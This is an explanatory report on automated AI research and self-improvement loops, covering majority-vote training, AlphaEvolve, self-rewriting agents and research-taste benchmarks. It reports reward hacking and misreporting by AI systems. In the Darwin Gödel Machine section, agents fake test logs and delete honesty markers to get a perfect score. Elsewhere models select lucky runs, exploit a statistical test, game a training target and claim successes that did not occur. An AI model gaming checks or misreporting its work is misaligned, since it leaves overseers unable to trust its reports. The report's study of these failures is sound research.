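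After the breakdown, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward, because the reward depends on how often the model's answers agree. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly through a problem but then gave the consensus answer, 0.

Tuning seems only to postpone the breakdown. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that come entirely from the model, including majority agreement and several measures of confidence. Accuracy tended to rise and then fall with every reward, but the failures differed. A reward for high probability led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole. Rewards for low uncertainty at each word led to repetition. Even with the most stable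 settings the researchers found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in every model tested except one that specialised in mathematics.

He and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of the training, voting makes the model settle on its first majority answer. Each round multiplies the odds of that answer by up to a fixed factor. If the odds double each round, an answer with a probability of 40 per cent rises to 57, 73 and then 84 per cent in three rounds, whether or not it is right. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model's preferred answer more probable without changing whether it was right.

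This makes the early gains puzzling. Wilson and colleagues point to TTRL, another voting method, which raised the accuracy of one model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Training must have turned many wrong majorities into right ones, which it could not do if training on each question changed only the answers to that question.

Their explanation is that questions share the model's weights. Each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong ones push in unrelated directions. A hundred pushes of size 1 add up to 100 if they share a direction, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated. Among 76 questions on which the majority answer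 was wrong, training on the whole batch still made the right answer more likely for 82 per cent.

They checked this by corrupting true labels. If each label is wrong at random with probability ε, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its full size. That factor is *J*, the difference between the rates at which a verifier accepts right and wrong answers. With 30 per cent of labels wrong at random, the expected update is 40 per cent of its full size. When they instead made the same share of errors systematic, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update lost its direction.

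The same reasoning may explain the breakdown. Giving one answer to every question is an error shared by all the questions, so a larger batch would not average it out. Majority voting also has a drawback before it breaks down, since Wilson and colleagues found that a model trained on true answers still ended ahead of one trained on majority votes.

Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which reintroduces outside feedback. They took the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, which kept training stable but meant the labels couldn't get better as the model improved. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, but a loop that needs increasingly hard problems can't rely on easy ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with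 128 problems or fewer and broke down with 512 or more. Voting may therefore work better for adapting a model to a small set of tasks than for continually improving it on a growing set.

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have. A stronger model starts with more reliable votes and may train for longer before it fails, but unanimous wrong answers would still receive the full reward, whatever the model's size.

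### Problems that the model sets itself

A model can also write its own questions and leave the marking to something else. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, does this for programming. As He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues describe it, the process has five steps:

1. A language model proposes a coding problem of suitable difficulty.
2. A computer runs code to establish the correct answer.
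3. The model tries to solve the problem.
4. The computer tests the model's solution by running it.
5. Training strengthens the successful attempts, and the improved model proposes new problems.

For example, the model could write a short program that removes duplicates from a list, and a list to run it on. Running the program gives the correct answer to the question "what does this program print?" No human has to write the problem or its solution, and the model's prediction doesn't affect the output.

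In R-Zero, also from 2025, one model proposes problems and another, the solver, answers each one many times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches it earns a reward. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is close to 50 per cent, and a penalty for repetition encourages variety.

The target of 50 per cent makes sense because the solver learns most from questions on which its score varies. If it is right with probability *p*, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. However, R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are right. It therefore rewards the proposer for finding questions on which those answers are split, and the majority-vote labels may become less reliable as the proposer improves. Absolute Zero avoids this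 problem because the output of running a hard program is as trustworthy as that of running an easy one.

He and colleagues class R-Zero with majority voting for this reason, and Absolute Zero with methods that have an outside check. They argue that outside checks can support improvement for much longer, since a compiler does not become less reliable as the model gets better. Their experimental evidence is preliminary. They trained small models on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. Each model judged whether its own expressions reached the target, which is much easier than finding one that does.

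At first the model exploited weaknesses in its own judgements, which became less accurate around step 200. They then recovered, while the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. A version that had already learned to follow instructions went from above 60 per cent accuracy to over 80 per cent. The judge was the model itself, although He and colleagues treat this as a case of external feedback. The result better supports the narrower claim that self-checking works well when the check is simple enough for the model to do reliably.

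Running code also can't show whether a problem is worth learning from. A model could generate a million puzzles about nested loops, solve them all, and improve at little else. Because the problems come from the model's own distribution, biased selection could narrow them just as it narrows synthetic text. Researchers can test for this by measuring whether performance keeps rising on useful tasks that the model did not write.

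Some researchers have instead looked for outside answers in a wider range of subjects. A paper by He and colleagues describes methods that reward a model for reasoning its way to a correct prediction of the next words in an ordinary document. Another method turns web material on law, physics and social science into multiple-choice questions with known answers. These rewards are easy to produce because people have already written the answers down, but their use is limited because much skilled work leaves no such record.

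### Environments for work without an answer key

To train a model to negotiate a contract or run a large computing cluster, developers need a realistic environment with a scoring rule that experts would accept. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news analysis, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. By some guesses, these companies use about 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. The article also describes a dispute over whether the need for such data will slow AI progress once AI has automated its own research.

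Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, expects the need for human data to shrink quickly. The case for this view runs as follows:

1. AI automates AI research early, because code is easy to check and the relevant experts already work at AI companies.
2. The automated researchers discover a learning method that is about as sample-efficient as a human, meaning that it learns as much from each example.
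3. A method that efficient would work across many fields, so AI could learn most skills in digital environments.
4. AI would then need only a small amount of human data, mainly to confirm that the method works outside those environments.

The main support for the second step is that people already learn this way. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Davidson also expects the high value of good data to attract the money needed to produce it, as he told Transformer.

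Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, thinks data will slow the process at the first step. AI research requires many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, coordinating parallel projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but have never written it down. Some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

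Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He thinks collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to the process. He also doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at inventing new approaches to learning, which the second step requires.

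Peter McIntyre reports a related shortage in practice. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several frontier AI companies, including some that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. Experts at breaking into AI systems must create the tasks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre says this could change, but warns that for now "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

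AI can increase what an available expert produces without replacing the expert. The employee in the workshop report by Toner and colleagues who used AI to generate about a thousand environments worked inside an AI company, where expertise was close at hand. The number of environments also doesn't measure their quality, so his example doesn't necessarily contradict McIntyre, though it seems to.

The comparison with a teenage driver is weaker than it looks because the teenager has spent more than 15 years learning how objects move and how people behave before starting the 20 hours of practice. It shows that a skill can take little practice once the learner has the right background, but not how much data that background requires or how long researchers will take to find a method that uses it.

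Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of shortage as one. Suppose a model needs 10,000 hours of recorded expert work to learn a skill, and 20 experts can each record 40 hours a week. Collecting the data takes twelve and a half weeks. If a better learning method needs only a hundredth as much data, each expert records for five hours and finishes within a day. Sample efficiency could therefore remove most of McIntyre's shortage. But if the model needs to learn how a change to a chip factory affects its output over three months, even a perfect learner has to wait three months for the first result. Reed's argument is strongest for this second kind of knowledge, which does not exist until someone has done the work.

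AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play as many games as its computers allowed. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took decades because safety and practical constraints limited how fast each round could go, according to a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited in Transformer. Better simulators could shorten the process for other skills, but a simulator must be accurate, and checking its accuracy requires real-world data.

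Despite their different forecasts, both sides expect that AI will need new methods and accept that some experiments take a fixed amount of time. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might last 60 years, however capable the AI that designed it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI would begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, or only after perhaps five or 20 years.

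A shortage of data could also slow some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, where feedback is easy to get, while its broader skills lag for lack of data. Growth could ease the shortage over time, because companies that use AI more also generate more data about how it performs. But this data accumulates at the pace of ordinary business, which is much slower than running code.

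### Better data or better algorithms

Data may matter more than the usual measures show. The AI researcher Beren Millidge claimed in 2025 that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Algorithmic efficiency, as defined, can rise without a new algorithm, for example when a company cleans up its data, adds worked solutions and trains the same network in the same way.

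Kang and colleagues held the network design and training method fixed and reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster by improving only the mixture of training text. If efficiency normally triples each year, that equals about one and a half to two years of progress, before counting the compute needed to rewrite the web pages. The result shows that better data can produce large gains, but it doesn't show that data produced most of the gains in frontier models.

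Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who think a lack of good data could hold AI back. They also cite an opposing argument by Ho and colleagues (2024) that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that new algorithms have much the same effect as more data. If so, continued research would keep making existing data go further, and data would be unlikely to become a bottleneck.

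The answer affects the strength of the whole feedback loop. If Ho and colleagues are right, AI researchers can raise efficiency by finding better algorithms, even with a fixed stock of data. They must keep producing better data if Millidge is right, which they can do quickly only where an easy outside check exists. A company with good records could measure the contributions of algorithms and data by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then comparing both with the old design trained on old data.

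## Code and architecture search: programs that an automatic score selects

A training algorithm is a program, and so is the description of the network it trains, so AI can search for better versions of both. A model proposes changes to a program, a fixed automatic measure scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The scores determine only which programs to keep, whereas scores in reinforcement learning change the model's weights. This search therefore feeds back into AI development only if developers use the resulting programs to build the next model.

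### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a working program with the changeable parts marked, and an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what follows as a loop:

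1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any advice from the user.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, usually as passages to find and replace.
4. The system applies the change and runs the evaluator on the result. Easy tests can come first, so that a faulty program fails before it has used much compute.
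5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

Two models wrote the code in the original system. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster and supplied more ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search doesn't settle too early on a single approach.

The evaluator supplies external feedback, though users can weaken its independence by having a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples to evolve programs of several hundred lines, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions to evolve functions of at most 20 lines. AlphaEvolve's results also improve with the underlying model, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. The loop can compound only if a better Gemini leads to better discoveries.

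Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announcement (2025) reports four gains in Google's own computing. Two involve kernels, small programs that carry out a basic operation on a chip.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Use in building Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, on average | indirect, through more available compute |
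| A matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster | direct, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used kernel | up to 32.5% faster | none reported |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | fewer unnecessary bits | only once the new chip is in use |

Only the matrix multiplication kernel has a reported effect on the training of Gemini, the model that helped find it. The 1 per cent saving is small, equal to a little over three days of ordinary progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The time saved for engineers may matter more, since optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

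A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs, though designing a whole chip involves much more than improving its circuits. The system also found better rules for what to keep in a memory cache in two days, when this had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these examples show what the method can achieve but not how often it fails.

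The method also depends on somebody writing a good evaluator. For most of the 50 or so mathematical problems that Google DeepMind tried, this took hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes some who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that requires experiments by hand.

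### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to its own code. The company Sakana AI developed it in 2025 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

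The system in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* combines a language model with an agent, the code that gives the model its tools and its way of working. In each cycle, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and scores the edited agent on programming tasks. An agent that is better at programming should also be better at editing itself. The agents added better tools for viewing and editing files, a step for checking their fixes, a way to rank several solutions, and a record of what had already failed.

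The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A version without self-improvement did far worse, and one without the archive also did worse. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that always continued from the current leader would have missed that agent.

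The gains an agent made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried over to other models, and an agent selected only on Python tasks also improved in languages such as Rust and C++. The search found better ways to use the language model but did not change the model itself. Sakana AI left improving the model's training to future work.

The experiments also produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Some agents wrote fake logs of passing tests that they had never run. These logs became part of the agents' context, so the agents later treated their changes as tested. The researchers then created a score for honesty about tool use, which used special markers to detect the fake logs, and asked the system to improve its score. It often found a real solution, but some agents deleted the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and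 one of them got a perfect score.

The researchers caught this by reading the archive's record of every change. Although the detection score was a fixed rule, it stopped being an external signal because the agent could edit the evidence the rule relied on. A system that rewrites itself is especially exposed to this problem if it can edit the code that monitors it.

Later systems address other weaknesses. An agent with a high benchmark score won't necessarily have good descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, human-written component to generate instructions for the next change. A hyperagent can edit that component too, which matters most outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't necessarily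 make an agent good at modifying itself.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across tasks and lines of descent to find out which changes helped, and bases its edits on that evidence. Earlier agents usually revised themselves after looking at one attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell a general weakness from bad luck. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, changes its own tools while working on a task.

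### Searching for network designs

Automated searches for neural network designs are older than language models. A conventional search needs a limited set of components and can only find designs that the set allows. A language model can write new components, which removes this limit.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, applied this idea to attention, the part of a network that relates each word to the others. The computation standard attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs computation proportional only to the length, but tends to be less accurate. Their system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that they class as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known design by human researchers.

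Language models may work best when combined with conventional search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a network and then divides it into slots with interchangeable parts, which a conventional search recombines. Asking the model for more and more designs brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and starting the conventional search at that point brought further gains. The combination worked best with capable models, since weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable set of parts.

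The main doubt about such searches is whether the designs they select also work in large models. Testing thousands of designs is practical only with small networks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved by 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year at the frontier, which suggests that some of the most valuable ideas help large models more. A search that scores small networks could reject those ideas and keep others that help only small networks.

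### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most searches of this kind happen inside companies, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a detailed public record. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model starts as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The clock stops when the model's prediction error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Contestants can change the network, the training algorithm or the kernels, but not the chips or the target.

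Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the speedrun's time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures AI capabilities, sorted these records by originality and the source of their ideas. METR (2026) attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3-fold to adapted techniques, and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the speedrun, which multiply to roughly the total. Early contributors were mostly catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records rested on a new idea, compared with about a third of the later ones.

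Shallow and moderate changes together sped up training about 21-fold, out of a total of 31-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. But speedrun times understate how useful deep ideas are elsewhere. Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two of the agents made the program about 1 per cent faster by improving how it used the chips. Another, called Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as a new invention, but noted that four random human records from the same period might look much the same. The records don't show how much people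 guided the agents or how many failed attempts came first.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

A record shows that an agent found an improvement, but not whether the improvement was worth the cost. METR (2026) therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the researchers below that budget and more expensive above it.

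METR first estimated the cost of people's work. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and had together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then corrected the estimates because they tended to be too low. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

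METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve the 78th record. Each model could use 32 H100 chips. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again, because training times vary by chance and the models had been selecting lucky training runs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, achieved a speedup of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent.

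The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He admired GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". Others were too brittle to accept. One stopped training at the first check that reached the target, and another froze part of the network just before that point. Both met the target without improving the training method in general.

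These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for a 1 per cent speedup, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The horizon also covers only agents working alone. A researcher with an agent might do better than either alone, although METR has found cases where AI help made people slower.

The same data show surprisingly little sign of diminishing returns. As the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human effort behind each 1 per cent speedup stayed about constant. In the Jones model, that means β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

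Newer models have done much better on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to how the weights are adjusted. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that agents had set a record of 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. By August, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps.

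Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 frontier models without internet access in August, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent. Models had exploited the statistical test in earlier experiments, so this time a record counted only if it passed a locked check based on eight training runs.

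No model found a fundamentally new method. The models were also repeating work that people had already done, and the training data of some may have included parts of the solution. METR's agents, by contrast, started from a program that contributors had already improved dozens of times, which left fewer easy gains. The August results therefore show a rapid rise in skill between models, but they can't be converted into an expenditure horizon.

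### Why the gains come in bursts

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents can beat the best human program and still not replace the people who wrote it. Think of the possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An agent picks quickly but can't reach above a certain height. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach, and let *h* and *a* stand for human and agent effort. The share of apples still on the tree is

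λ × *e*^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ) × *e*^(−*h*)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. If the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples, and $1,000 buys a human effort of 0.1 or an agent effort of 1, ten times as much, the results are as follows.

| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by the agent alone |
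|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| $4,000 | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| $8,000 | 55.1% | 30.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400, but the best plan is to switch to people after $1,350. By then the agent has taken most of the apples it can reach, so another dollar picks more if it goes to people. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, so two agents are worth less than two people.

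A new model should therefore cause a jump in progress, after which progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. The next model can improve the program further, which causes another jump. In practice, frequent releases would make these jumps hard to tell apart. An agent's measured ability also depends on who has already worked on the program. METR's starting point already included at least one agent's improvements, which probably shortened METR's expenditure horizons.

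The Jones model can't represent this because it describes the state of research with one number, *A*. Two equally efficient programs would have the same *A*, even if one still had all its easy improvements left and the other had none.

When the task is AI research itself, the improvements an agent finds also make it more capable. Whether this sustains itself depends on how many improvements lie just beyond its current ability. Suppose we measure ability in points, and finding each additional 1 per cent of all possible improvements adds 2 points. If the next point of ability brings 0.6 per cent of the improvements within reach, finding them adds 1.2 points, and each step is larger than the last. If it brings only 0.4 per cent within reach, the agent gains 0.8 points, and the steps shrink. So a loop can speed up at some levels of ability and fade at others, depending on how many improvements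 each new point brings within reach.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that agents tend to make easy improvements. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for two days to improve a small training program, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, but many were adjustments to constants. Cunningham and Shetty also cite several benchmarks in which agents found quick speedups but no new algorithms. In one, an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python with calls to an existing library.

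The model defines a low apple as any improvement an agent can find, so it can't predict what the next agent will be able to find. Fable 5's run suggests that the limit may be less sharp than the model implies. Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the gap on the first day and another 41 per cent over the following week or so. Its returns were clearly diminishing, but it had not run out of improvements.

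### Low ceilings and neglected parts

Some programs have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat the best known solution on about three quarters of the mathematical problems it was given, and Novikov and colleagues think many of those solutions are already optimal.

A program with no ceiling of its own can still run into one if it is only part of a larger process. Suppose that training a model requires two steps whose compute costs add up. In a case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies of the two parts:

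1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 2, each part accounts for half the cost and *A* is 1. If AI then improves only the second part, doubling *A*₂ raises *A* to 1.33, a tenfold gain raises it to 1.82, and a hundredfold gain raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited gains in the second part could only double *A*, because the first part would still cost as much as before.

Gemini's kernel is a more extreme case. Making it 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

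This also limits how long the feedback loop can accelerate. Let *s* be the second part's share of the total cost. A 1 per cent gain in that part raises overall efficiency by *s* per cent, so the loop weakens as the part gets cheaper. For these two parts, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for accelerating growth in overall efficiency becomes

*d* + *c* × *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1

Here *d* is the direct effect of the second part's efficiency on further improvements to it, and *c* is the strength of the path from overall efficiency through AI capabilities to those improvements. The last term on the left reflects the part's falling share of the cost. If *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 2.4, the left side starts at 1.2, so growth accelerates. But the left side falls below one once the second part has improved by about 27 per cent and the whole process by only about 12 per cent. Overall growth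 then slows, even though nothing has happened to the AI or its score. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of temporary growth spurt.

Growth can pick up again if AI starts to improve the neglected part, and developers have a strong incentive to direct it there as that part comes to use most of the resources. The speedrun's contributors, who are mostly human, have made similar shifts. Their early records came mainly from changes to the network's architecture, while later ones relied more on attention, the optimiser and kernels.

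But that part may be neglected because it is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a change costs little, such as in making a finished model run faster. Changes to architecture are harder to check. Developers can test a new design inexpensively on a small network, but METR notes that they may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know how a pre-training method performs in a frontier model.

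## Automated experiments and the computing power they need

In a search such as AlphaEvolve's, a person sets the question and how answers are scored. In the automated experiments loop, the AI system chooses the question, designs a trial and interprets the result. For example, a model might learn more if it is trained on the hardest problems last. The system has to decide whether that idea is worth testing, how large a model to test it on, what to compare it with, and whether a 1 per cent gain is real or due to chance. Those decisions require research taste, and every test requires computing power. Much of the dispute about how fast AI could improve itself is about whether plenty of good judgement can make up for a shortage of compute.

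### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper with as little human help as possible. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, developed them into hypotheses, planned experiments and assessed the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote up the findings. People made the final choice of ideas and stopped most of the failing projects.

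Three of the four projects failed. The fourth showed that a plausible way of detecting attacks on AI models breaks down. Its paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

The failures came from both judgement and execution. One project was meant to combine an existing world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, with an existing planning method. When training hit time limits after 1 per cent of its steps, the agent swapped in a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. The project also used a single random seed, which makes it impossible to tell a real effect from chance. In another case, agents kept comparing methods even though their baseline performed 95 per cent below published results, which made any comparison meaningless.

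The agents also reported successes that had not happened. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the agent that assessed the results. Instead of reading the raw logs, it relied on summaries written by the agent that had run the experiments, so it missed the external feedback that the measurements could have provided.

Four projects are too few to show how common these failures are, and the models date from 2025, so the study is most useful as a list of failures to look for in newer systems.

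### Measuring taste in compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgement from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks are unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and runs one experiment at a time. The Researcher sees a practice score, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

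Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same budget and the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the baseline expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

In 2023, GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

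The quality of the final results has improved much more steadily. Relative to the expert's score after the full 40 hours, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the hours pass. Suppose an expert reaches 95 per cent of their final score after 20 hours and takes another 20 to reach the rest. A model that always scores 5 per cent below the expert finishes where the expert was after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 0.5. A model that always scores 5 per cent above the expert reaches the expert's final score after about 20 hours, so its multiplier is about 2. A gain in quality of only about 10 per cent has raised the multiplier fourfold. The three-month doubling time is therefore a fair measure of compute saved, but a poor guide to how much better the discoveries are.

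Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result may reflect the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than any gap between models and people.

The gap between models and humans is clearer in how they treat evidence. In the best human runs, people first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, a weakness Trehan and Chopra had seen in much older models. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

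All eight tasks come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the practice data, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. The multipliers of the two models tested fell by half or slightly more, to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human baseline still had the score, so the comparison understates the models' performance. Even so, the result suggests that part of what looks like taste is the ability to improve a visible score.

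### Choosing what to study

*TasteVal* gives every Researcher a problem to work on. The ability to choose a problem is harder to test, because it may take months to get a result that shows whether the choice was good.

Anthropic tested smaller choices with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. For Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

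The test deliberately used moments when the human researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win 42 per cent overall. The judge was also a Claude model and may share the blind spots of the models it judged. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers.

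In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experienced researchers. Random guessing would do as well as that 60 per cent about one time in 25.

The human figure also needs care because the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, which the models could not do. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reply to a reader's question confirmed that the researchers had agreed more often than chance only after this step. If experts' first impressions of a proposal barely agree, they are a poor signal for training a model to choose projects. *TasteVal* has a better signal because it scores what the experiments found, but it applies only after somebody has chosen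 the problem.

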